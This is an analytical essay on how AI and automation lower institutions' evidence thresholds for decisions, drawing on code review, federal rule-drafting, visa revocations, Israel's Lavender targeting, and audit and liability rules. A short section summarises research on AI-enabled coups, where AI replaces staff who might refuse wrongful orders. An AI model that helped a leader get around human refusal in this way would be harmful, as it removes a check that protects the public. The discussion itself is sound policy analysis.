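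A language model can change which decision is the easiest way to close a case. If an insurer's reviewers have to write up every refusal, approving is easier. Once software drafts the explanation, refusing is just as easy, and patients lose the protection that the extra work gave them, although nobody has changed a rule. At the patent office, where rejecting an application takes the most work, the same change might help.

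Institutions adopting AI should check whether the people affected can contest a decision before it does harm. A right to appeal isn't enough if few people use it, as happened in Michigan.

An institution has room to experiment with AI if it suffers the consequences of its own mistakes, sees them quickly and can undo them. Four recent cases range from software development, which roughly meets these conditions, through rule-making and immigration, to war, which meets none of them.

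### Code that fewer people read

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the company's code, which another developer normally reviews before merging it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers' main estimate is that developers' own use of AI multiplied their output by about 1.5, and they couldn't tell how much of the remaining growth came from AI.

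The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The company filled the gap mostly with automated review:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

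The company was now handling about 310 pull requests for every 100 it had handled before. By these percentages, the number that received a written comment from a human rose from 39 to about 65, so reviewers were doing a greater amount of careful work. But the number that no human reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

The share of code changes that developers later undid didn't rise. If the old kinds of change were as reliable as before, the additional ones can't have been much worse, which is evidence that the threshold for merging code didn't fall. He et al. claim only that quality didn't drop suddenly, because developers undo a change only when somebody notices a fault. A security hole, or a design that makes the code harder to maintain, can go unnoticed for years.

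The company was in a good position to take this risk because it bears the consequences of many of its own mistakes and its developers can undo a bad change quickly. Many open-source projects are in a worse position, because volunteers maintain code that strangers rely on. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of the merged open-source pull requests that people had written with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. Projects also approved such changes from contributors with little stake in the code faster, and with less scrutiny, than those from core members. Those changes may have been simpler, but we'd expect the opposite pattern if maintainers were saving their attention for the contributors they knew least.

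### "Good enough" regulations

When an American agency makes a regulation, it normally publishes a draft with its reasons, invites public comment and then issues a final version. This can take years. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to have Google's Gemini model write the drafts. According to meeting notes, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said the department didn't "even need a very good rule on XYZ" and wanted one that was "good enough." He also said that Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes to produce a draft, and that a rule could go from idea to White House review in 30 days.

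That could be a sensible standard for a minor rule, or for a rule about a hazard that will hurt people while lawyers revise the text. It is harder to defend for rules that keep aircraft and gas pipelines safe. Passengers and people who live near pipelines would suffer most of the harm from a mistake, and the department might learn of it only after an accident. Zerzan also said "We're flooding the zone", which suggests that he wanted more rules as well as faster ones.

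Drafting is also how rule-writers discover problems, such as a conflict with an existing law. At a demonstration in December 2025, the presenter told staff that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work, and one employee left thinking their job would be to proofread. The sample document Gemini produced looked like a proposed rule, but a staff member recalled that it contained the justification and lacked the text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations.

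A draft rule still has to go through public comment, which gives outsiders a chance to catch mistakes. But *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) notes that agencies are developing AI tools to sort those comments too. The Treasury has reported a tool that finds regulations to repeal and drafts the documents. If one model writes a rule and another condenses the objections, an engineer's warning about a faulty brake standard may never reach a person who understands it.

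The department has since written a policy on AI (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2026). It is dated 26 August, though its effective date still reads "JULY XX". The policy requires a "qualified and responsible employee" to review and validate AI results used in final documents, but it sets no minimum time for the review. Prompts and outputs disappear after seven days unless staff file them as official records. Someone who challenges a rule in court a year later might therefore find well-written reasons but no record of how the department arrived at them. The policy is stricter about decisions that affect the department's own employees. For those decisions, the department's lawyers must help ensure that nobody treats AI output as an independent finding of fact.

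ProPublica based its account on department records and interviews with six employees, and the department didn't respond to it. The account is good evidence of the standard officials intended to apply. The effect on the rules is unknown because the one AI-drafted rule ProPublica identified was still unpublished.

### Revoking visas in batches

The US State Department had revoked more than 100,000 visas by 12 January 2026, a year into President Trump's second term, according to EconoTimes' *State Department Says Visa Revocations Since Trump's Return Top 300,000* (2026). The count passed 175,000 by 10 August and 300,000 by 20 October, so more visas were revoked in the last ten weeks than in the previous thirty. Much of that increase may come from a plan to revoke up to 200,000 business and tourist visas held by people who had sought asylum, which Scripps News' *US set for largest mass visa revocation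 in history* (2026) described in August. The department attributed most of the first 175,000 revocations to "criminal activity", according to Greene's *The Trump Administration Has Revoked More Than 175,000 Visas* (2026).

Nobody outside the government knows how many of these decisions involved AI. Axios' *State Dept. to use AI to revoke visas of foreign students* (March 2025) reported on a programme called "Catch and Revoke". It included AI-assisted reviews of tens of thousands of student visa holders' social media accounts for apparent support of Hamas or other designated terrorist groups. The State Department told the Washington Examiner that people who support such groups threaten national security. The digital-rights group EFF said the programme's full scope was unclear.

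A simpler system is much better documented. It matched names between databases and, as far as officials have described it, used no language model. At a hearing in April 2025, Judge Ana Reyes questioned Andre Watson, a senior official at the Department of Homeland Security, about students who had suddenly lost their records in SEVIS, the government's database of foreign students. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Hearing on Motion for Preliminary Injunction or Summary Judgment* (2025) shows how this happened. Between 10 and 20 employees, helped by contractors, ran the names of nearly 1.3 million students through a police database in two to three weeks. They got more than 16,000 hits, narrowed them to about 6,400 and sent those names to the State Department. The State Department revoked over 3,000 valid visas and asked Homeland Security to terminate the SEVIS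 records of students whose visas had already expired.

One of those students was Akshar Patel, whose name was on a list of 735 that Watson sent on the afternoon of 1 April. The State Department answered within 24 hours, and 15 minutes later a Homeland Security official wrote, "Please terminate everyone in SEVIS." Patel's only police record was a reckless-driving citation for speeding. The case had been dismissed, and he had told the government about it at least twice.

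The government later looked for students it had confused with someone else and found 23, or about 0.4% of the 6,400. The matching was accurate, but a match proved very little, because the police database includes missing people and people whom police arrested but prosecutors never charged. Many of the matches involved traffic offences or dropped charges, according to WBHM's *Minor infractions lead to big problems for international students*. An agency that measured only how often its software identified the right person would have missed this problem.

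Watson testified that his staff had reviewed the hits case by case and sorted them by charge and outcome. AIP's *Visa and immigration policy* says it remains unclear whether that review spared anyone. The government's lawyer argued that terminating a record was only a "red flag" for further investigation, and that Patel had been in the country lawfully throughout. But officials had entered "failure to maintain status" in Patel's record, which the lawyer conceded was not the best description. They had evidence that might justify a closer look and recorded it as a finding. The judge pointed out that they could have written to the universities instead.

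Officials also produced weak justifications by hand. In a separate lawsuit over students' political speech, the government admitted looking into more than 5,000 people named on Canary Mission, a private website that lists student protesters, according to Good Morning America. In September 2025 the judge ruled that officials had intentionally deterred non-citizens from exercising their right to free speech. The Knight First Amendment Institute reports that Homeland Security's letters recommending action largely repeated unverified allegations from its analysts' reports. State Department officials then wrote memos recommending deportation. The three documents in such a file may all rest on one unchecked claim. With a language model, an agency could produce the same paperwork for every person named on Canary Mission.

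### Twenty seconds per target

Reporting on Lavender, a system the Israeli military used in Gaza, describes a very short review before an irreversible decision. Lavender helped intelligence units rank people by how likely they were to belong to militant groups. In an April 2024 investigation excerpted by Longreads (2024), Yuval Abraham reported that early in the war the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without requiring them to check its reasons or the raw intelligence. One source said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure the person was male. Truthdig's *Israel Using AI to Write Kill Lists in Gaza* reports that the aim was to remove the "human bottleneck" and that the army knew the system made errors in about 10% of cases.

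A quick check can be useful if it tests for the most likely mistake. Suppose software marks 10,000 people as targets, 1,000 of them wrongly, and 50 of those are women. A reviewer who only confirms that each target is male would catch those 50 mistakes and miss the other 950.

The military disputes this account. In a reply quoted by The Conversation, it said analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that each target meets the definitions in international law, which contradicts the claim that officers had no duty to check. The Conversation also cites a Middle East Eye report in which Israeli intelligence called human review of every AI-generated target "not feasible at all". The allegations deserve serious weight because they come from numerous members of Israel's intelligence services, as Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes, but outsiders can't check them.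 Records of how long analysts spent on each target, and how many they rejected, would resolve much of the dispute.

If the reports are right, commanders lowered the evidence threshold themselves, as Australian officials did when they chose to average incomes. Lavender let the commanders apply the lower threshold widely. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* says such systems generated more targets in a day than staff could in a year. The army suffers little when it kills the wrong person, may never learn of the mistake, and can't hear an appeal.

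### Staff who can refuse

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar give a reason to keep people in institutions even if people decide no better than software. Leaders who wanted to seize or abuse power have always needed soldiers, officials and clerks to carry out their orders, some of whom might refuse, stall or warn others. If AI can do those jobs, a leader needs fewer people to cooperate.

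If each employee has a 5% chance of refusing a wrongful order, there is a 64% chance that at least one refuses when the order needs 20 employees, but only about a 10% chance when it needs two. Real refusals are less predictable, because people are influenced by their colleagues and a manager may be able to replace a lone objector. The argument also assumes that staff can recognise a wrongful order, will risk their jobs over it and are hard to do without. Michigan's staff met some of those conditions when they resisted making fraud findings they thought too harsh, but officials in Australia went on averaging incomes for years.

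Staff can also tell outsiders what is happening, even if they go along with it. Much of what the public knows about the Transportation Department's plan and about Lavender came from insiders who talked to reporters. If software had done more of the work, fewer people could have talked to them.

The argument is strongest when an order is plainly wrong, uses force or takes away someone's rights, and needs many people to carry it out. People's ability to refuse offers little protection against ordinary mistakes, because a reviewer with 25 seconds per case can't object to an error she hasn't noticed. AI systems could refuse too. Davidson and his co-authors also want AI developers to set rules that stop their systems from helping with a coup, though such rules protect the public only if the leader can't remove them.

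### The case against bottlenecks

A staff shortage also hurts people. Suppose an agency receives 1,200 benefit claims a month and has enough staff to decide 1,000. After a year, 2,400 people are waiting, and a new claimant waits almost two and a half months. The queue delays people who qualify just as long as people who don't, so it is a poor way to keep out weak claims.

Bagley (2019), in *The Procedure Fetish*, argues that the legal steps American agencies must complete before they act, such as studies, hearings and defending their decisions in court, favour whoever gains from leaving things as they are, though lawyers tend to regard them as neutral safeguards. If an agency needs ten years to restrict a pollutant, the delay benefits the factory but not its neighbours. He argues that opponents of regulation understand this and have proposed extra procedures so that agencies will give up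 or struggle to act. According to the Niskanen Center, writers who want government to build and deliver more, including Ezra Klein and Jennifer Pahlka, have taken up his argument.

Bagley's reasoning about legal procedure also applies to limits on staff time. Human review in banks kept out sound businesses as well as bad risks, and some Black-owned businesses got loans only when lenders automated. An institution that defends its backlog as a safeguard should be able to show that the backlog stops more bad decisions than good ones.

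Bagley's argument assumes that other checks remain when procedural requirements are removed: Congress, the president and the internal rules that agencies adopt voluntarily. Those checks may be enough for a regulation that takes months to finish, but Congress can't intervene in the 15 minutes between two emails about 735 students. Internal checks also need staff, and the Transportation Department has lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since Trump returned to office, including more than 100 lawyers, while planning to produce rules faster. Bagley acknowledged in 2019 that Trump's presidency was an awkward time to argue for fewer constraints on government, but he thought it was a mistake to design the law around one president.

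The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because delay harms people waiting for benefits but protects innocent people who face accusations, along with some guilty ones. Bagley's case is most convincing when an institution is giving people something or protecting them from a hazard, and can correct its mistakes. The case for staff who can refuse is most convincing when the institution is about to detain, deport, fine or kill someone.

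Watson's testimony is an example of how weak the protection can be in that second kind of decision. Judge Reyes remarked that if the government deported everyone ever caught speeding, very few people would be left. Watson answered that he didn't know whether it had "the capacity at this present time". His reply was offhand, but the obstacle he named was a lack of capacity, which better software can remove.

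## Which rules and designs keep thresholds from falling?

A staff shortage protects people from bad decisions only until the institution buys better software. After that, a rule has to protect them, and the right rule depends on why the standard is likely to fall. Some institutions face no consequences for their mistakes, and some accept poor evidence. Some don't know about mistakes they would correct, and some decide more cases than anyone can check.

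### Making the decision-maker pay

Rules that make an institution bear more of the loss from its mistakes should raise its threshold for acting. In the earlier model, with no processing cost, an institution that bears the whole loss acts when it is 75% sure, while one that bears a tenth of the loss acts at 23%.

Mortgage buyers do this with repurchase agreements, which can make a lender buy back a loan that broke the underwriting rules. A lender that followed the rules owes nothing if the borrower has bad luck and defaults. But the agreement works only if the buyer discovers the breach while the lender can still pay. If the buyer discovers one breach in three, and a third of the lenders have gone bankrupt by then, a lender's expected loss falls from 300 to about 67 and its threshold falls from 75% to 40%. Penalties can also be too harsh, and fear of them may be why lenders refused sound applicants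 before the Federal Housing Administration's 2016 change.

The US ability-to-repay rule, in force since January 2014, requires mortgage lenders to make a reasonable, good-faith judgment, backed by documents, that the borrower can repay. If a lender doesn't, the borrower can sue within three years, or use the violation as a defence against foreclosure at any time. The regulator estimated that a successful borrower would receive almost $30,000 from a lawsuit and over $50,000 from a foreclosure defence.

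Lenders can avoid most of this risk by making "qualified mortgages", which originally required a debt-to-income ratio of 43% or less. Loans that Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac or a government agency would buy or insure were exempt from that limit. The limit therefore applied mainly to "jumbo" loans, which are too large for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy and made up about 5% of the market.

DeFusco, Johnson and Mondragon (2019), in *Regulating Household Leverage*, compared jumbo loans above and below the limit, before and after the rule, and used the exempt loans as a check. They estimated that the rule eliminated 15% of jumbo loans above 43% and pushed another 20% to or just below the limit. Interest rates on the remaining high-ratio loans rose by only 0.10 to 0.15 percentage points. The regulator had predicted the small rate increase but not such a large fall in lending.

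Liability changed lenders' behaviour even though no borrower had yet sued when DeFusco and his co-authors were writing. Lending fell most among lenders that relied on brokers or other firms to collect borrowers' documents, and among those that didn't keep the loans they made. A lender has good reason to lend less if it may have to defend documents that someone else collected.

The limit seems to prevent few defaults. DeFusco and colleagues used loans from 2005 to 2008 to estimate the effect of applying it to the whole market before the financial crisis. It would have lowered the five-year default rate on loans from 2007 and 2008 by about 0.2 percentage points, while as many as 24% of the 2007 loans defaulted. Jumbo loans with ratios just above 43% had performed no worse than those just below. The limit turned away borrowers because of a ratio that predicts default poorly, as Freddie Mac had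 found in the 1990s.

This is evidence against the 43% limit, but not against the duty to check borrowers' income. Lenders had to document income on both sides of the limit, so comparing the two sides can't show how many bad loans the documentation prevented. The rule may also have benefits that individual default rates don't measure. *Why the Ability to Repay Rule Is Vital to Financial Stability* (2020) defends it against a 2015 critique, which predicted that it would fail to limit housing bubbles because lenders would underestimate their liability. DeFusco and his co-authors also suggest that limits on debt may matter more for house prices and household spending than for defaults. The regulator has since replaced the 43% limit with one based on the loan's price, but lenders must still verify income and debts.

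Since the financial crisis, American law has required companies that turn loans into bonds to keep at least 5% of the credit risk, a rule known as risk retention. Its strength depends on which losses the company keeps. If a $100 million pool of loans loses $2 million, a company that bears 5% of every loss pays $100,000, while one that must absorb the first $5 million of losses pays the whole $2 million. In the model, an institution that bears 5% of the loss acts when it is only 13% sure, so the first arrangement looks far too weak. American rules allow either one. They also exempt pools of qualified mortgages, so they put little pressure on most mortgage lending.

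Similar penalties could apply to wrong refusals. The hypothetical Medicare contractor in an earlier section earned $500 for each refusal but lost that fee if the patient won on appeal, and one in ten wrongly refused patients won. To make wrong refusals unprofitable, the contractor would also have to pay more than $4,500 each time a patient won. A penalty that large might also lead the contractor to approve treatments that patients don't need.

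### Fixing what counts as evidence

Penalties work less well on public agencies, because taxpayers pay them and the responsible officials may have left their posts. Specifying what an agency must know before it acts is a more direct approach.

In October 2015, two months after Michigan stopped letting its MiDAS software decide unemployment fraud cases, the U.S. Department of Labor issued *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 1-16*. It told states to contact the person before finding an overpayment and to verify any database match independently. It also required staff, not software, to decide whether someone had committed fraud.

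The U.S. Department of Labor's later set of answers, *Federal Requirements to Protect Claimant Rights in State Unemployment Compensation Overpayment Prevention*, deals with averaging. The man described earlier worked for the first five weeks of a quarter and claimed benefits for the other eight, but looked like a cheat once Michigan averaged his wages. Under the federal rule, the state must ask both him and his employer what he earned each week. If neither answers, the quarterly total alone isn't enough for the state to find that he was overpaid.

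The rule allows averaging over shorter pay periods, up to a month long. If the employer reports the man's earnings for such a period, the state must try again to get weekly figures. If it fails, it can divide the pay among the weeks of that period, but it must tell him and give him a chance to correct the result. Averaging could then assign some of his five weeks of wages to a few weeks of his claim at most, instead of all eight.

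Under the guidance, a state also can't treat someone's failure to answer a request for information as proof that it overpaid them in earlier weeks, which is roughly what Michigan and Australia had done. It may stop paying them, provided it warned them and gave them time to reply.

Under the 2015 letter, states couldn't use software to find overpayments without input from staff. The later answers let software find a non-fraud overpayment if the person had a proper chance to respond and the employer or another party has supplied enough information to calculate the overpayment for a given week. Staff must still decide whether there was fraud, because that depends on credibility and intent. This division of work is sensible because a clerk adds little when the calculation is a subtraction based on confirmed weekly pay.

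Averaged wages led to many of Michigan's false fraud findings, so the ban addresses a common source of error. Its effect on false findings across the country is unknown. The rule about intent seems to have worked less well. NELP, a workers' rights group, reports (2023) that many states commonly label most overpayments as fraud with little evidence of intent. If so, having a person make the decision hasn't ensured that the person looks for evidence.

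Enforcement is part of the problem. The U.S. Department of Labor still lists the letter as active, and compliance is a condition of the grants that pay for states' unemployment offices. But withholding those grants would be difficult because it would hurt claimants too. The department also doesn't certify vendors' software, so each state must work out whether the product it is buying follows the rules.

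A fixed evidence rule has drawbacks even when states obey it. Some people will keep money they weren't entitled to because an employer never replied. Agencies may also respond to a ban on one bad method by finding another. The requirement to establish earnings for a particular week is harder to evade than the ban on quarterly averages, because it would also exclude a language model's guess based on someone's social media posts.

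### Auditing decisions that nobody appealed

An institution can break an evidence rule for years if nobody checks. Appeals are a poor check, for the reasons given earlier. Random audits, like the inspector general's sample of denied Medicare Advantage requests, also cover people who never appeal.

Suppose an agency makes 500,000 adverse decisions a year. Auditors pick 1,000 at random, re-examine them and find that 50 are wrong, an error rate of 5%. At the usual 95% confidence level, the margin of error is:

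1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0135

That is about 1.4 percentage points, so the agency's true error rate is probably between 3.6% and 6.4%, or 18,000 to 32,000 wrong decisions a year.

The margin of error depends almost entirely on the sample size, so 1,000 audits would be just as informative about 5 million decisions. At three hours each, they would take 3,000 hours, or about two full-time employees' work for a year. An agency that automates can therefore keep auditing properly even if it can't afford to have staff review every case.

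However, a falling threshold is slow to show up in the overall error rate. Suppose the software acts when it is at least 75% sure, and 20,000 of the 500,000 decisions fall between 75% and 80%. About 22% of those should be wrong. If the evidence behind them deteriorates and 40% are wrong, the agency's overall error rate rises only from 5% to 5.7%, well within the margin of error. The random sample would include only about 40 of these cases, too few to measure the change well.

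A second sample of 500 cases from just above the cutoff would show whether the standard has fallen, because its margin of error would be about four points. A lower standard should show up first in these cases. The auditors need to draw a new sample from just above the cutoff whenever the agency moves it, and judge those cases by the old standard.

For some decisions, an institution can also learn from cases that fall just short of its cutoff. An insurer could pay for treatment in 200 randomly chosen cases that it would narrowly have refused, then check whether the patients benefited. This is one of the few ways around the selective labels problem. Doing the same with accusations would be unethical, because an agency would have to penalise people it didn't believe were guilty.

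Auditors have to look for new evidence. If they had checked Robodebt's debts against the department's method, they would have found that the software had divided the income correctly. To find the real problem, they would have had to ask employers what people earned each fortnight. Auditors should also decide each case before seeing the software's answer, to avoid automation bias.

An institution that audits itself can make the results look better than they are, as the US patent office did with its examiners' error rates. Outsiders should therefore choose the sample and publish the error rate. Someone must also have the power to act on the findings, or a known fault can continue for months, as it did in Michigan.

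### Limiting growth

Because an audit takes time, an institution can harm many people before it learns something is wrong. Limits on volume reduce that harm. For example, a law could require an immediate audit whenever an agency's monthly adverse decisions exceed the previous year's monthly average by 25%. Robodebt's sudden growth would have triggered such an audit almost at once.

Growth alone doesn't show that the standard has fallen, since a recession can double the number of benefit claims and refusals. A sudden increase should therefore trigger an audit but not automatically stop the decisions. An agency could easily avoid the audit by increasing its decisions slowly, and at 2% a month they would still double in three years.

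Another approach is to increase appeal capacity as the number of decisions grows. For example, an agency might send 10,000 debt notices a month, 5% of which are appealed, and have enough judges for the resulting 500 hearings. If software lets it send 40,000 notices a month, and the appeal rate and number of judges stay the same, 2,000 people a month will want a hearing. After a year, 18,000 people will be waiting, and the judges will need three years to hear them all.

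A law could forbid the agency to send more notices than it has judges to handle, or to collect the money while an appeal is pending. Federal guidance on unemployment benefits is less strict. The U.S. Department of Labor lets states start recovering an overpayment before the deadline to appeal has passed, unless state law forbids it. Any rule on appeal capacity should base the number of judges on the number of notices. If it used the number of appeals, an agency could save money by making it harder to appeal.

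### What happened when papers became cheap

Academic conferences are already trying limits of this kind, because AI has made papers much less work to write but experts still have to decide which ones to accept. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions a year in 2025 and 2026. For 2027, STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* describes the concern that AI tools make it much easier to produce papers on important open problems without understanding those problems.

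STOC now limits each author to five submissions. It publishes every submission under its authors' names, partly so that people submit only work they will stand behind. An author must also record a video explaining the paper. The committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, and perhaps many more without the new rules, and the conference's public list has 1,665.

The per-author limit didn't keep submissions at their old level, though there might have been even more without it. Submissions to STOC roughly doubled, while those to two other theory conferences grew by 50% and 66%, according to the committee. A per-author limit restrains only the most prolific people, so the total can still rise when more people submit.

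ICLR, a much larger machine-learning conference, has a limit more closely tied to its capacity for review. *Submission policies for ICLR 2027* allows each author to submit only one paper none of whose authors is qualified to review other submissions. About 20% of the previous year's submissions had no qualified author. ICLR accepted those that reached full review at about half the rate of papers with an author on the programme committee. Under the new rule, a group that wants to submit more papers has to include someone who can share the reviewing.

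The organisers admit that this gives qualified reviewers a reason to sell their names as "gift" authors. It also restricts experienced researchers from other fields. The conference's separate limit of 20 papers per author is much looser, since fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded that number the year before. ICLR's submissions still tripled to 60,000, by STOC's count.

STOC's video requirement helps show whether authors understand their work, as well as addressing the volume of submissions. As with the written reasons for a refusal, AI has made a good paper weaker evidence that its authors understood the subject. The requirement adds little work for authors who understand their proof, because they can explain it for 20 to 30 minutes without much preparation. Authors who don't understand it will find this much harder.

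Watching all the videos would take about 700 hours, or seven hours for each of the 99 committee members. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers don't have to watch them but may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. Authors may use AI to prepare their slides, so a confident speaker could still bluff. STOC won't announce its decisions until February 2027, and it has no comparison group to show whether the videos improved them.

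A conference can also increase its capacity to review. Feige (2026) argues in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* that AI can make reviewing faster and better. STOC lets reviewers use it. If AI can reliably check proofs, experts can spend their time judging whether a result matters. An agency could adapt the video requirement by having the official who signs a fraud finding explain the evidence to the accused by phone. An official who hadn't read the file would struggle to do that, and the accused might point out a mistake.

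### Friction that produces information

Some legal scholars argue for keeping institutions inefficient on purpose. In *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (2015), Hartzog, Conti and colleagues propose that police who automate one stage of their work should preserve or add human effort at another. For instance, if cameras detect offences, a person should decide whether to issue the ticket.

Some researchers argue that legislators wrote many laws expecting police to enforce them only occasionally. Police officers normally ignore a driver who is slightly over the speed limit for a few seconds. In an earlier experiment, the researchers found that an automated system could give a typical driver more than 500 speeding tickets in an hour's commute. Such a system would leave the speed limit unchanged but greatly lower the threshold for punishment in practice.

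In Modesto, California, one officer spent a few hours each day checking about 40 possible red-light violations that cameras had recorded. He rejected about 20% of them, for example because a large vehicle blocked the line or he couldn't identify the driver. This kind of review could work because he had photographs and enough time to examine them. If the city had installed ten times as many cameras without hiring anyone, he would have had to let a backlog build or check each case much more quickly.

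Hartzog and colleagues acknowledge that inefficient enforcement has drawbacks. Cities lose revenue and must pay more staff, and police officers can use their discretion to harass minority drivers. Full automation would remove some of the traffic stops in which that happens. The theory also gives little guidance on how much inefficiency to keep, which makes it hard to distinguish a safeguard from an ordinary backlog.

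Ohm and Frankle, in *Desirable Inefficiency*, describe more selective designs in computing. An iPhone locks for longer after each wrong passcode, which slightly inconveniences an owner who mistypes but seriously hinders a thief who needs thousands of guesses. The stock exchange IEX sends every trade through 38 miles of coiled cable, adding a 350-microsecond delay meant to deter certain high-speed trading strategies. An ordinary investor would never notice the delay.

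An agency could halve its weekly limit on notices whenever an audit finds too many errors. This would slow the agency down before mistakes accumulated, but let it work at full speed while its record was good. A fixed waiting period is cruder because it delays sound and bad decisions equally.

Steps that slow decisions are most useful when they also produce evidence. If a welfare department had to spend ten minutes phoning an employer before sending each debt notice, 20,000 cases a year would require about two full-time employees. The 866,857 possible overpayments that Robodebt's planners intended to pursue would require about 85 employees for a full year. The department could afford this if the debts were real, and the calls would reveal many that weren't. A mandatory one-month delay would also slow the department, but would produce no evidence about the debts.

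Speed has another drawback, according to Susser (2022). In fields such as lending, health insurance and law enforcement, people expect decision-makers to be deliberate, impartial and accountable as well as accurate. A phone call from an official may matter to someone who has lost their benefits, even if it doesn't change the result.

### What the law required in late 2026

Most laws on automated decisions require a person to be involved, or at least available. Few specify what that person must know before acting.

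| Law or guidance | Role of a person | Standard of evidence for a decision |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 22 | Restricts important decisions made solely by software | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | A person must be able to understand, override and stop a high-risk system | None |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | People can ask for human review of important automated decisions | None |
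| California's SB 1120, on health insurers | A licensed clinician decides medical necessity | The patient's own circumstances, not group data alone |
| US federal guidance on high-impact AI | Trained staff oversee the system | None, but agencies must test the system |
| US guidance on unemployment benefits | Staff decide fraud | Earnings for the particular week |
| Australia after Robodebt | Varies by programme | Averaged income alone can't prove a welfare debt |

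Article 22 of the GDPR has exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises or that the person has explicitly agreed to. In December 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily, which made it harder to avoid the article by having a clerk approve each result. The ruling doesn't set a minimum accuracy for the score.

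Britain's 2025 Act now lets institutions fully automate most important decisions, with tighter limits where sensitive data such as health records are involved. Institutions must tell people about such decisions and let them object, ask for a human to intervene and contest the result. These rights help people who use them, but Michigan's experience suggests that many won't. The Act counts a decision as automated if it had no "meaningful" human involvement, so its protection depends on how regulators and courts interpret that word.

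The EU AI Act comes closer to addressing weak review. Its Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias. For some uses of facial recognition, two people must separately confirm a match. The Act also requires an appropriate level of accuracy from the system as a whole, but that requirement doesn't set a standard for refusing a particular person a loan or a benefit. An amendment has postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and benefits, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

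California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, is more specific. An insurer's software must take into account the patient's medical history and circumstances, and can't rely solely on data about a group. The clinician who makes the decision must also consider the patient's history and the treating doctor's recommendation. A doctor who refused 50 claims in ten seconds without opening the files would violate the law. But the law sets no minimum time for a review and no standard for how sure the clinician must be.

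The US guidance on high-impact AI, an April 2025 memo from the White House budget office, covers systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. Federal agencies must test these systems before using them, monitor them afterwards and provide ways to appeal where appropriate. Testing could reveal a falling standard only if the agency compares the system's decisions with the right evidence. Agencies can waive the requirements in some circumstances, and the memo doesn't cover national security systems.

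Australia's most important change for welfare debts came from a Federal Court case in November 2019, when the government conceded that averaged income hadn't been enough to prove a debt against one recipient, Deanna Amato. Since December 2020 recipients have reported their pay when they receive it, and the government can fill in many of the figures from employers' payroll reports, so it has much less reason to average.

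The Royal Commission also recommended a general law on automated government decisions, publication of the rules and algorithms, and a body to audit them. The government accepted these recommendations at least in principle and began consulting on a legal framework in November 2024. From 10 December 2026, a separate privacy reform will require organisations to disclose in their privacy policies what kinds of important decisions they use computers to make. Disclosure can help outsiders find faulty schemes, but it doesn't prevent agencies from running them.

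Rules written only for AI may miss some of the worst cases. The EU AI Act and the American memo both exclude software that only follows rules set entirely by people, so neither would clearly have covered Robodebt or MiDAS. The GDPR applies to automated decisions of any kind, and the ban on averaging quarterly wages applies even when a clerk does the arithmetic.
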